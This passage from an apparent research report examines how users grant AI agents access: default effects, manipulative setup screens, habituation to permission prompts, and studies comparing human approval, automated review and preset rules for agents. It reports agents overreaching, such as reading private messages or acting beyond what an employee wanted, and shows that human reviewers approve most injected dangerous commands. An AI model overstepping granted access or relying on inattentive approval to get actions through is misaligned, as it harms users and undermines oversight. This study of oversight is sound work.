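
Suppose that a share *s* of users keep any default they are given, and the rest make their own choice. Of those who choose, a share *p* give the agent some extra access, such as sending mail without asking. Then:

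- with the access on by default, the share of users who end up with it is *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*;
- with the access off by default, the share is (1 − *s*)*p*.

Suppose 70% of users keep the default (*s* = 0.7) and 30% would accept the access if they had to choose (*p* = 0.3). Then 79% of users end up with the access when it is on by default and 9% when it is off, a difference of 70 points, which equals *s*. Turning it on by default gives 49% of all users access they would have declined, while turning it off leaves 21% without access they would have accepted.

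The model is crude, but experiments that included a group without a default can test it. The results for the two defaults determine *s* and *p*, and *p* should match the share of people who consent when they have to choose.

| Study and choice | Default on | Default off | *s* | Predicted with no default (*p*) | Observed with no default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Goldstein, organ donation | 82% | 42% | 0.40 | 70% | 79% |
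| Chandrashekar and colleagues, organ donation | 73.5% | 62.5% | 0.11 | 70% | 70% |
| Johnson and colleagues, emails, positive wording | 89% | 60% | 0.29 | 85% | 89% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, emails, positive wording | 93% | 89% | 0.05 | 93% | 93% |
| Madrian and Shea, joining the plan | 86% | 37% | 0.49 | 73% | No such group |
| Madrian and Shea, exact default settings | 61% | 1% | 0.60 | 3% | No such group |

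The model's predictions are decent, but it can't account for the negatively worded emails in the replication, where the effect was reversed. None of the values of *s* reaches 0.7. If we instead use 0.27, based on the average in the meta-analysis, the shares with access become 49% and 22%. The default still more than doubles the number of users with access, but it no longer determines the outcome for most users.

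The highest value in the table comes from a bundle of settings that hardly anyone would have put together on their own. An agent's setup flow is more like that bundle than like a single question about emails, so a value near the top of the range seems plausible for the flow's settings as a whole.

The model assumes that whether people keep a default is unrelated to what they want, which is often false. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, 74% of employees earning under $20,000 kept all the default settings, against 30% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000. The groups most inclined to save without a default were also the most likely to replace the default settings with their own. If 70% of the users who want the extra access keep any default, but only 40% of those who don't want it do, the share with access under default-on falls from 79% to 58%, and the share under default-off stays at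 9%. The model also treats *p* as fixed, but a default can change what people want by looking like advice or giving them experience of the product.

### From pensions to agents

These findings apply most directly to settings that take effect when the user does nothing, such as the preselected permission mode in Claude Code, ChatGPT's low-risk level and the memory that a new dot starts with. They apply less well to an OAuth grant, which Ruth makes only by clicking Allow. Whether she clicks thoughtfully depends on her reading and attention. The default effect is therefore better evidence about who reviews an agent's actions than about what the agent can reach, with exceptions such as the apps that are on by default in ChatGPT Business.

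Agents also differ from pensions in how often users notice the default. A user whose agent asks before every action sees that setting dozens of times a day and has a constant reason to change it, while one whose agent doesn't ask may not notice the setting for months. People's refusals of yearly pension increases suggest that this frequency matters. If it does, users will change cautious defaults sooner than permissive ones, and a single value of *s* for both would be wrong.

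Even if people soon change an agent's default access, that default could matter a lot when judged by the worst outcome it allows. An agent can send, delete or copy a great deal on its first day, and switching it to a stricter mode in the second month won't undo any of that. By contrast, a pension default that people abandon after a year has done little, because savings build up slowly.

None of the experiments above randomised an AI agent's default access, so the value of *s* for agents is a guess. Anything from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first weeks would fit the evidence from other fields. A maker could measure *s* fairly easily by randomly assigning new users to start with approval for every action, start with automated review, or choose a mode themselves. Three months later, it would need to count how many users are in each mode and ask them which mode they believe they are in.

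## What do manipulative setup screens add to a default?

A default alone can't grant access that requires a click, such as Ruth's OAuth grant to Tern. A maker that wants more people to press Allow has to influence that choice, for example through the layout, the wording or the number of steps to refuse. Dark patterns can therefore give an agent more access.

### When is a default a dark pattern?

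The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" more than a decade ago, and researchers and regulators have since published many competing lists. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) combines the 262 entries in the main lists into 64 types on three levels. One type is the "bad default", such as a setting that starts out sharing personal information without the user's knowledge. It belongs to a broader group called interface interference, in which the screen favours some actions and makes the alternatives harder to find.

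A preselected option isn't necessarily a bad default. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes two conditions for a dark pattern: the design lacks something the standard version of a feature provides, and the difference benefits the maker at the user's expense. If Tern's maker had preselected asking before every action, the design wouldn't meet the second condition. Automated review is harder to judge because it spares users dozens of prompts a day, and agents are too new for anyone to say what the standard version is.

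*The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray, Kou and colleagues, 2018) offers an earlier taxonomy that is easier to apply to single screens. It sorts 118 examples into five strategies. Besides interface interference, these are nagging (persistently interrupting people), obstruction (making a process harder than it needs to be), sneaking (hiding relevant information) and forced action (requiring one thing before giving access to another). The table below matches seven features of setup screens to these strategies, though several would fit more than one. Most of the examples come from the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Deceived by Design* (2018).

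| Feature | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preselection | Interface interference | Google personalised search ads unless the user found the setting and switched it off |
| Unequal buttons | Interface interference | Facebook offered a bright blue button to accept and a grey one to manage settings |
| Hidden refusal | Obstruction | To keep face recognition off, Facebook users first had to open "Manage data settings" |
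| Repeated asking | Nagging | An app keeps requesting location access from people who have refused it |
| Bundled consent | Forced action | Facebook users had to accept all the new terms or delete their accounts |
| Warning only on refusal | Interface interference | Facebook warned people who declined face recognition that strangers might impersonate them |
| Hard reversal | Obstruction | Google promised easy deletion of data, but its dashboard was difficult to navigate |

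### The Norwegian inspection

The Norwegian Consumer Council, a government-funded consumer group, examined these screens in spring 2018. Facebook, Google and Microsoft were all showing existing users new privacy settings as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, was about to take effect, so the inspection mostly covered migration flows. Staff clicked through them with newly created accounts and compared the results with their own accounts.

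On Facebook, accepting everything took four clicks, while limiting the use of data took 13. One page was headlined "Turn on face recognition if you want us to use this technology", but pressing "Accept and continue" turned it on. Users who tried to close the pop-up were told they had to finish reviewing the settings to keep using Facebook. This was false, at least on phones, where they could leave and decide later. The desktop version showed red dots suggesting that messages were waiting, even when there were none.

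Windows 10 came out best. Accepting and refusing took the same number of clicks, Microsoft preselected nothing, and it told users that their device would work equally well if they shared less diagnostic data. It still steered users a little by showing a brightly lit bulb beside one option to share data and a dimmed bulb beside the refusal, and by making them answer before they could get into their computers.

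The Council notes that Windows depended less on making money from personal data than Facebook and Google did. So the company with the least to gain from unfair screens had the fairest ones, though three companies are too few to establish a pattern. After the report came out, consumer groups in several European countries asked their privacy regulators to investigate (Fortune, 2018).

An inspection like this can document a design, but measuring how many people would have refused on a fairer screen takes an experiment.

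### Mild and aggressive pressure

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested manipulative designs on American adults, weighting the sample to resemble the country's online population. The figures here come from Strahilevitz's (2022) presentation of the same name to California's privacy agency.

In the first experiment, participants answered questions about privacy. The researchers then falsely told them that they had been identified and signed up for a data protection plan, which would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. One group got a plain choice between accepting and declining.

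A second group saw mild dark patterns. The screen preselected "Accept and continue (recommended)", and the only alternative was "Other options". Anyone who picked that had to choose a statement saying they did not want to protect their data or credit history. A third group saw the same two screens followed by more aggressive ones. People who kept refusing had to wait through up to three pages of text with ten-second countdowns, and then saw a final prompt on which the researchers counted "No, cancel" as accepting the plan.

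| Result | Plain choice | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit as refusing | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Quit the survey | Not reported | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The mild version more than doubled acceptance and caused almost no extra anger. The aggressive version raised acceptance by a further 12 to 16 points but drove away one participant in nine. A company that tried both would have good commercial reasons to settle on the mild one. Its customer surveys would probably not reveal a problem, because all the resentment came from people who had declined the plan.

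The second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested the techniques separately. One was a trick question about whether participants would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of those who saw it signed up by answering yes, but half of that third then said they hadn't accepted anything. Another version put the price in small grey type at the bottom of the page. People who saw it were in a better mood afterwards than those who saw the plain version, so users' mood is a poor test of whether a screen is fair.

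Raising the price from $8.99 to $38.99 a month had no significant effect on acceptance, which fell from 19.8% to 17.3%. Strahilevitz concludes that dark patterns matter far more than price. That may be too strong, because the first month was free and 74% of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. Many people probably never expected to pay. Users might similarly grant an agent access, intending to cut it back later.

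Less educated participants were easier to manipulate. Dark patterns raised acceptance from 7% to 18% among those with a high school diploma or less, and from 18% to 22% among university graduates. The less educated group still accepted less often, but dark patterns narrowed the gap from 11 percentage points to 4.

### Which features matter most?

Studies of consent notices, the pop-ups that ask website visitors to allow tracking, isolate single features better. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, showed different notices to 82,890 visitors on a German shopping website over about four months. The visitors didn't know they were in an experiment until afterwards.

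Preselection had by far the largest effect. One notice listed types of tracking with a checkbox for each. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 0.16% accepted when the boxes started empty and 83.55% when they started ticked. Most visitors ignored the notice and aren't counted in those percentages. Of everyone who saw the ticked boxes, about 30% of phone users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything.

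Internal data from Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices, had a similar gap, 5.6% against 98.8%, across three million decisions on 2,000 websites. Those websites chose their own designs, so this comparison isn't an experiment, but it makes it unlikely that the gap on the shopping site was a fluke.

In the simple model used above for pensions and emails, the German figures give *s* = 0.83, higher than any value for either. They also imply that only about 1% of visitors would accept all tracking if they had to choose. But when the notice offered plain Accept and Decline buttons, more visitors accepted than declined. Neither result looks like a settled preference, and most people were probably pressing whatever made the notice go away. Visitors took a median of four to eight seconds to answer, and 44 of the 61 who clicked and then filled in a survey said they had clicked because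 the notice annoyed them.

Colour mattered less than preselection. On a notice with only an Accept button, highlighting the button instead of showing it as plain text raised acceptance from 39% to 51% on phones and from 21% to 27% on desktops.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) measured how hiding the option to refuse affects consent. A browser extension showed 40 people in the United States eight kinds of consent notice during their normal browsing. Moving the "Reject all" button from the first page to a later one raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the purposes of tracking or the companies involved on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Whether the notice blocked the page or sat in a banner made no difference to consent, although people ignored banners much more often.

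Participants rarely looked past the first page, where 93% of their interactions happened. When the researchers later showed them a record of their answers, 11 at least somewhat disagreed that it matched their ideal settings, and another 11 only somewhat agreed. They most often blamed the design of the notices. The sample was small, young and mostly recruited through a computer science mailing list, so the exact figures may not apply to other people, though if anything, these participants were probably harder to fool than average.

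Some people refuse even when a screen makes refusing harder. In the German study, about as many visitors refused by unticking preselected checkboxes, which took five or six extra clicks, as by clicking a single Decline button. People with firm views will put up with some extra effort, at least when they can see how to refuse.

Some people also accept because they misunderstand what refusing does. Utz and colleagues asked 94 visitors what would happen if they declined tracking, and 28 expected to lose access to the website. That fear is more reasonable for someone setting up a new agent, because an assistant can't answer emails without access to a mailbox, and the user has no easy way to tell which other permissions it needs.

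### Few studies of AI setup

Research on dark patterns in AI products has mostly examined what happens after setup. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites DarkBench, a test in which roughly half of conversations with 14 language models contained dark patterns. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) and *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) test whether manipulative websites can mislead an agent browsing for someone. This matters for access because an agent might click through another company's consent screen on the user's behalf.

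Few studies examine the screens on which people set up AI agents. Zhang and Wang's review of web agents covers a related problem, deceptive options for revoking access. The misleading warning in Claude Cowork may be another case of manipulation, but it could also have been a mistake. The experiments on data plans and tracking make it likely that manipulative setup screens would work on people setting up agents, but they don't show how many makers use such screens.

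### Tern's setup in two versions

Suppose Tern's maker writes two versions of Ruth's setup. Both ask for her mailbox, her Documents folder, her browser data, the company card and automated review.

| Step | Neutral version | Manipulative version |
|---|---|---|
| First screen | The first of five separate requests | One large button, "Set up everything (recommended)" |
| Starting state | Nothing preselected | All five items on |
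| Refusing | "Don't allow", the same size as "Allow" | A small grey link, "Customise" |
| Explanation | What Tern can do with the access, and without it | "Tern may miss urgent orders", shown only to people who refuse |
| After a refusal | Tern asks again only if a task needs the access | Tern asks again every Monday |
| Clicks to accept everything | 5 | 1 |
| Clicks to refuse everything | 5 | 8 |
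| Withdrawing access later | One switch for each item | An email to customer support |

The eight clicks consist of opening "Customise", switching off five items, saving the changes and dismissing the warning. Neither count includes the mail provider's own consent screen, which Tern's maker doesn't control and which looks the same in both versions. That screen gives Ruth another chance to refuse, though after pressing "Set up everything" she may see it as one more step to get through.

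If Ruth accepts everything, both versions leave Tern with the same tokens, files and settings. An auditor who saw only the resulting access couldn't tell whether she had considered the five requests or just pressed the largest button. To judge that, the auditor would also need to see the screens.

The one advantage of the manipulative version is that a user who wants to allow everything can finish in one click. A maker could offer the same speed fairly by putting "Allow all" and "Refuse all" side by side.

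### Measuring instead of guessing intent

Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate people. Outsiders can rarely prove that a designer did this knowingly, because a faint grey button might be intended to manipulate or might just be a style choice. Gray, Santos and colleagues avoid this problem by defining dark patterns according to how they impair people's choices, whatever the designer intended. California's privacy law also refers to an interface's effect.

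A second objection, that every layout steers users, is true even of Tern's neutral version. Nouwens and colleagues found that more detail on the first page lowers consent, so five separate requests would probably get fewer acceptances than a pair of "Allow all" and "Refuse all" buttons. Windows 10 had to put one option above the other, and Microsoft put sharing on top. But layouts differ widely in how strongly they steer. Switching between a banner and a blocking pop-up left consent unchanged, while moving the refusal to another page shifted it by more than 20 points.

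Much of this steering can be measured without knowing anyone's motives. Nouwens and colleagues wrote a program that applied three tests to the consent notices on 680 popular British websites: whether consent required a deliberate act, whether refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and whether optional boxes started out empty. Only 11.8% of the sites passed all three. Half had no "Reject all" button anywhere. Tern's manipulative version would fail the second test, because refusing takes eight clicks and accepting takes one, and the third, because it has preselected items.

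Strahilevitz proposes a broader "symmetry principle". Under it, a company that keeps asking people who refused location tracking to reconsider would have to ask people who accepted just as often. If it shows "Are you sure?" after a refusal, it would have to do the same after an acceptance. It also couldn't describe one option more negatively than the other. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) checks whether the choices a privacy policy promises match the easy actions visible on the screen. For agents, the same check could reveal a help page that promises users they can disconnect at any time when the app has no button for it.

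Counting clicks misses some forms of pressure. Windows 10 would pass a click-count test despite its dimmed light bulb, and the program that Nouwens and colleagues wrote didn't assess colour or button size. Requiring accepting and refusing to take equal effort can also be a mistake. An extra confirmation before Tern can delete mail permanently makes accepting harder than refusing, but it protects Ruth. Strahilevitz accepts obstacles in front of options that few people want, and *Beyond Dark Patterns* would allow the extra confirmation because the maker gains nothing from it at Ruth's expense.

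The trick question about the data protection plan suggests that setup screens could also be tested by asking people afterwards what they agreed to. If half of those who gave Tern their browser data don't know that they did, the screen has failed, even if its buttons are symmetrical. Makers could ask users this in the same randomised trials that would measure the effects of their defaults. The trial records could also help establish intent, because a company would find it hard to call a design accidental if it had tested two versions and kept the one it knew left users unaware of what they had accepted.

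## Do people read and weigh permission requests?

Equally prominent buttons and unchecked boxes only help people who look at what they are agreeing to. Researchers have studied this behavior most closely on Android phones, where people have seen permission requests both before installing an app and while using it.

### The Android installation screen

Early versions of Android showed an app's permissions once, on the last page before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Android's designers chose this moment because they expected people who saw frequent prompts to start pressing OK on all of them. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether anyone used the list.

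Researchers surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app ads. Only 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they downloaded an app. Because people tend to exaggerate how careful they are, the researchers also met 25 users in a coffee shop and, without mentioning security, watched them install a coupon app on their own phones. Of the 24 who had installed apps on their own before, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who ignored it said they used to look.

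Few people understood the list either. In a quiz about what particular permissions allow, 8 of 302 respondents answered all three of their questions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers included at least one right option. The design caused some of the mistakes. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

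In the coffee shop, only 9 of 25 people could say whether an app on their phone was able to send text messages, which is no better than guessing. The question is hard because a user can be sure that an app can't do something only if they know that a separate permission for it exists, and Android had 134 permissions. Ruth would have the same trouble with her mail provider's screen, which lists the scopes Tern requested but not the others it could have requested.

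In the survey, 57% of respondents claimed to have turned down an app because of its permissions. In the interviews, seven of 25 people made the same claim, and five of them could support it when the researchers asked for details. Only two of the 25 had noticed permissions, understood them reasonably well and acted on them.

### Asking at the moment of use

Felt and colleagues also pointed out that an installation screen lacks context, because the user can't see which feature needs which permission. Other researchers made similar criticisms. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) describes a study that logged what apps accessed on 36 people's phones and showed them examples at the end of a week. The participants would have liked to block about a third of the accesses.

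From version 6.0, Android asked users for each sensitive permission when an app first needed it. Once the user agreed, the app normally kept the permission. These prompts are therefore more like an agent's request for calendar access the first time it needs a calendar than a request before every action.

Bonné and colleagues followed 157 Americans for six weeks and asked them about their permission decisions right after they made them. Participants denied 16% of requests, and about half denied at least one. The most common reasons for a denial were that the app shouldn't need the permission, that it would probably work without it, and that the user could always grant it later. People said they had wanted the screen to go away in only 13% of denials. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) found almost the same denial rate, 16.7%,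 in about 36,000 decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. Both samples consisted of people willing to install an app that monitored them, and people who care more about privacy may deny more requests.

These reasons suggest that many people think about a request when they can connect it to something they are doing. Cao and colleagues tested this by asking participants which permissions they expected, first at installation and again after each prompt. Participants denied 26.9% of the requests that they said after the prompt were unexpected, and 12.2% of those they said were expected. But they answered after making their decision, and someone who has just refused a request may be more inclined to call it unexpected. The answers given at installation avoid this problem, and they showed a smaller difference. Participants denied 14.2% of the requests they hadn't expected at installation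 and 10.2% of those they had.

People were bad at predicting requests at installation, mostly because they expected too many. Depending on the type of permission, participants expected a request but never saw it in 68% to 83% of the cases where they expected one or an app made one. Some of those requests might have appeared later if the participant had used another feature. Still, if new users assume that an app will request nearly every permission, an excessive request won't surprise them.

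It is doubtful that explanations from apps made people more likely to grant permissions. People denied 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of the others, but the first figure leaves out some refusals. Many explanations had a "Not now" button, and anyone who pressed it never reached Android's own prompt, where denials were counted. Cao and colleagues identified 540 such refusals, compared with 1,804 explanations that were followed by a decision in Android's prompt. Including the 540 would raise the denial rate for explained requests to about 28%, though this is a rough estimate because one person may have dismissed the same message several times.

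*Explanation Beats Context* (2021), an online study with 473 participants, compared combinations of timing and explanation. It found that explanations had a stronger effect when people saw them upfront, and that timing mattered less when the app gave a reason. An explanation on a setup screen could therefore supply some of the context the screen otherwise lacks, though the user has to trust that what the maker says is true.

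Many people also wanted to grant narrower access than they could. For 24% of the grants that Cao and colleagues asked about, the participant would have preferred to give temporary access. When Android 10 let people restrict location access to when they were using the app, two thirds of those who granted access chose the restriction. So some standing grants last longer than the user would like because the screen offers no shorter option.

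### What repetition does to attention

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues observed it in brain scans of people looking at security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

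A drop in brain activity doesn't prove that people make worse decisions, because they make no real decisions in a scanner. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) therefore combines a scanner study with a field experiment. In the scanner study, 15 people looked at warnings on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Their attention declined over the week and recovered only partly overnight.

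For the field experiment, the researchers built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. They named four dangerous permissions, such as charging the user's credit card and deleting photos, and told the students never to install an app that requested one. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule, and the researchers warned them that they could lose course credit for breaking it too often. The analysis covers 102 students, who saw 7,248 permission screens. About a third of the screens included a dangerous permission.

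At the start, the students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same screen design rejected 55%. Another group, whose screen kept changing in appearance, still rejected 76%.

This decline occurred even though the students saw fewer than five screens a day. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each additional screen of the fixed design reduced the odds of rejecting a dangerous app by about 2.7%. Over 71 screens, roughly what an average student saw, the odds fall from 8:1 to about 1.2:1.

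Habituation to identical screens probably accounts for a good part of the decline in compliance, because compliance fell much less in the group whose screens changed. Students in either group may also have noticed that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule, which could explain some of the decline. The students still cared about the dangerous permissions at the end, rating their concern at 6 out of 7 on average.

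### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents show users far more permission prompts than app stores do. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

An approval rate can't show whether people read permission requests. If nearly all of an agent's requests are safe, a careful reviewer should approve nearly all of them. Suppose one user studies 100 requests and refuses the three harmful ones, while another refuses three at random. Both approve 97%, but the second will probably let all three harmful actions through.

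Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of Claude's work plans that users reject. This makes it hard to argue that users simply agree to whatever Claude proposes. But people can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much more carefully they check plans for danger.

To test whether people notice dangerous permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment, and partway through each session the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Anthropic also ran the same commands through automated review. The table is derived from Anthropic's published totals.

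| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated review blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated review allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and automated review blocked 89%. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943, six more than automated review alone. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands that automated review missed, so the testers were no better at catching the cases where a second opinion would have been most useful.

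People did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, although people who get through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the beginning. Either way, fatigue can't be the main explanation, because five out of six dangerous commands got through even early in a session. Vance and colleagues cite a similar figure from a 2013 experiment. People saw the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession before its content changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

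The study's 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have assumed that the test environment was safe, so developers protecting their own code might do considerably better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. An agent's real mistakes are often harder to spot because a harmful command can look like a reasonable next step. The study does show that people paid to test software will usually approve a plainly dangerous command when it looks like another routine prompt.

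The result for automated review also needs some caution, because Anthropic ran this comparison before making automated review the default and so had an interest in the outcome. Its earlier article describes a harder test, using 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Some of the 52 actions were in the test because an employee had caught and refused them. Anthropic says in the article that automated review shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

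Data from actual use are consistent with the tester study. Anthropic graded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

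### What software practitioners say they consider

The tester study recorded decisions but not the reasons for them. Salerno and colleagues asked about reasons in their interviews and survey, in which 107 people answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. People could choose more than one answer. The 48% figure is probably too high, because people tend to overstate their caution in surveys.

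Almost all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81% were more willing when the limits of the access were clear. Most (77%) said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 56% would never give an agent full administrative control of a computer. About two thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task they had given the agent.

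Some of their limits would rule out the usual setup of a personal assistant. In the survey, 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. The researchers had asked mostly about coding, where an agent rarely needs a mailbox, and people often share more than they say they would. Still, most of these experienced users object to the access that Ruth gave Tern on its third screen.

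Reversibility came up mainly in the interviews. Deleting a backed-up file is much less serious than making a system change that nobody can undo, and one participant relied on backups and version control to recover from an agent's mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether and how the user can reverse an action. That would give people a reason to slow down for a few requests instead of trying to read all of them equally closely.

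People weigh all these considerations less when they are tired of requests or short of time. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another stops reading them altogether when something is due in three hours. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a preference. Ruth might approve 40 emails in a row because she trusts Tern with email or because she wants to finish before lunch. A system that learned from her clicks would give Tern standing permission in either case.

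Refusals can be ambiguous too. One participant denied several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The participant couldn't tell whether the new method respected the earlier refusals. Denying one command may mean that the user dislikes that method or that the agent should give up the whole approach, and a plain Deny button doesn't show which.

The survey has the usual weaknesses of self-reports, and its participants were volunteers, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented. The participants were also software professionals, and someone like Ruth would find it harder than they would to judge whether a command is risky or a scope is too broad.

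### Deciding before the first task

A setup screen has one clear advantage over a runtime prompt because it appears before the agent has worn out the user's attention. But people bring habits from other products. Android users ignored the permission list at installation even though they saw it only once for each app, probably in part because about 90% of apps showed them some permission warning. Ruth has clicked through many consent screens before Tern's, so good timing alone won't make her read this one.

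Setup also comes before the person knows what the agent will do. Ruth can decide then whether she trusts Tern's maker and whether any assistant should be able to reach her bank, but not whether Tern will ever have a good reason to delete mail permanently. The practitioners said they rely heavily on whether a request fits the task and whether they expected it, which nobody can judge before there is a task. Users face the same problem when they write rules in advance.

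This evidence supports the claim that people grant agents much of their power without deliberate choice, although people approve requests without weighing them at runtime as well as during setup. A careless click during setup matters more because it can cover thousands of actions, while a runtime approval usually covers one. Ruth could withdraw excessive access later in her settings, but Android users seldom did. Only 8% of the decisions that Cao and colleagues recorded were made in the settings menu, and most of those granted a permission rather than withdrawing one.

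Approving a plan falls between setup and the individual prompt. The user has already described a task, so she can compare the plan with what she wanted, and she makes one decision instead of fifty. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not whether they would notice a dangerous step in one. Anthropic could test that by repeating its experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

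## Do people set better limits when they choose rules in advance?

An agent's maker could have users set a few general rules at setup, such as never deleting anything, instead of asking for broad access once or for approval every time. In August 2026, Yan compared this design with two that products already use: approval of every action and automated review.

### A day with 18 actions

Yan recruited American adults through the testing service UserTesting, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed results from 113 people. They all supervised an assistant through the same scripted day, in which it sorted out their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The day was simulated, so no real money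 or data was at risk.

One group chose whether to allow or deny each action. A second group had automated review, for which a model had judged each action before the study began. The model let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. It could not block actions, so participants did all the blocking in this group. Automated review would have done worse if the model had missed some of the overreach.

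The third group first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. The options were "allow" (the assistant could act on its own), "ask" (it had to check with the participant first) and "never" (it could not act at all). Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

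| | Approved every action | Automated review | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Runtime prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set rules blocked the least overreach. In Yan's statistical model, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than those with automated review (3 to 26). After correction for multiple comparisons, the evidence that rules did worse than approving every action is fairly good (p = 0.009), but the evidence that they did worse than automated review is only suggestive (p = 0.068). Required actions mostly went ahead in all three groups, so the stricter groups weren't simply refusing everything.

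The rules reduced the number of prompts, but setting them took about half a minute, and the total time saved compared with approving every action was small enough to be due to chance. Yan expects the savings to add up because people set the rules only once. On these figures, a second identical day would take the rules group about 45 seconds less than the group that approved every action.

### Most of the rules decided nothing

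Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" in all four categories. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the assistant is about to act.

The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions between them. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the remaining 199 to the participants, who approved 133. So 148 overreach actions ran, and participants had approved 90% of them at runtime.

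If participants had answered those 199 prompts as strictly as the people who were asked to approve every action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did. Protection was therefore weak mainly because participants answered the prompts leniently. The few firm rules worked as intended, though the "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

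Participants had considered two examples in each category before the day began, and their answers help explain why they chose "ask" so often. In 66 of the 140 cases, the participant answered the two examples differently, and 53 of these became "ask" rules. This makes sense, because someone who wants the assistant to delete junk mail but not old records can't express that in a single rule about deletion. In another 52 cases, the participant had wanted the assistant to ask both times, and nearly all of these became "ask" rules. When participants had answered "never" to both examples or "allow" to both, they made that answer the rule in only 11 of 22 cases.

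This reluctance let through some overreach involving private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with any task. Ten people chose it and 23 chose "ask". If all 35 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of overreach, about the same as with automated review. The participants couldn't have known this in advance, though. Ruth couldn't sensibly choose "never" for private information either, because Tern has to read her supplier emails to be useful.

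Some people also approved things they had earlier rejected. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule produced a prompt for an overreach action after the participant had answered "never" to the matching example, and participants approved 24 of these. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or found it harder to refuse a specific, helpful-sounding offer than a general one.

### Implications for setup screens

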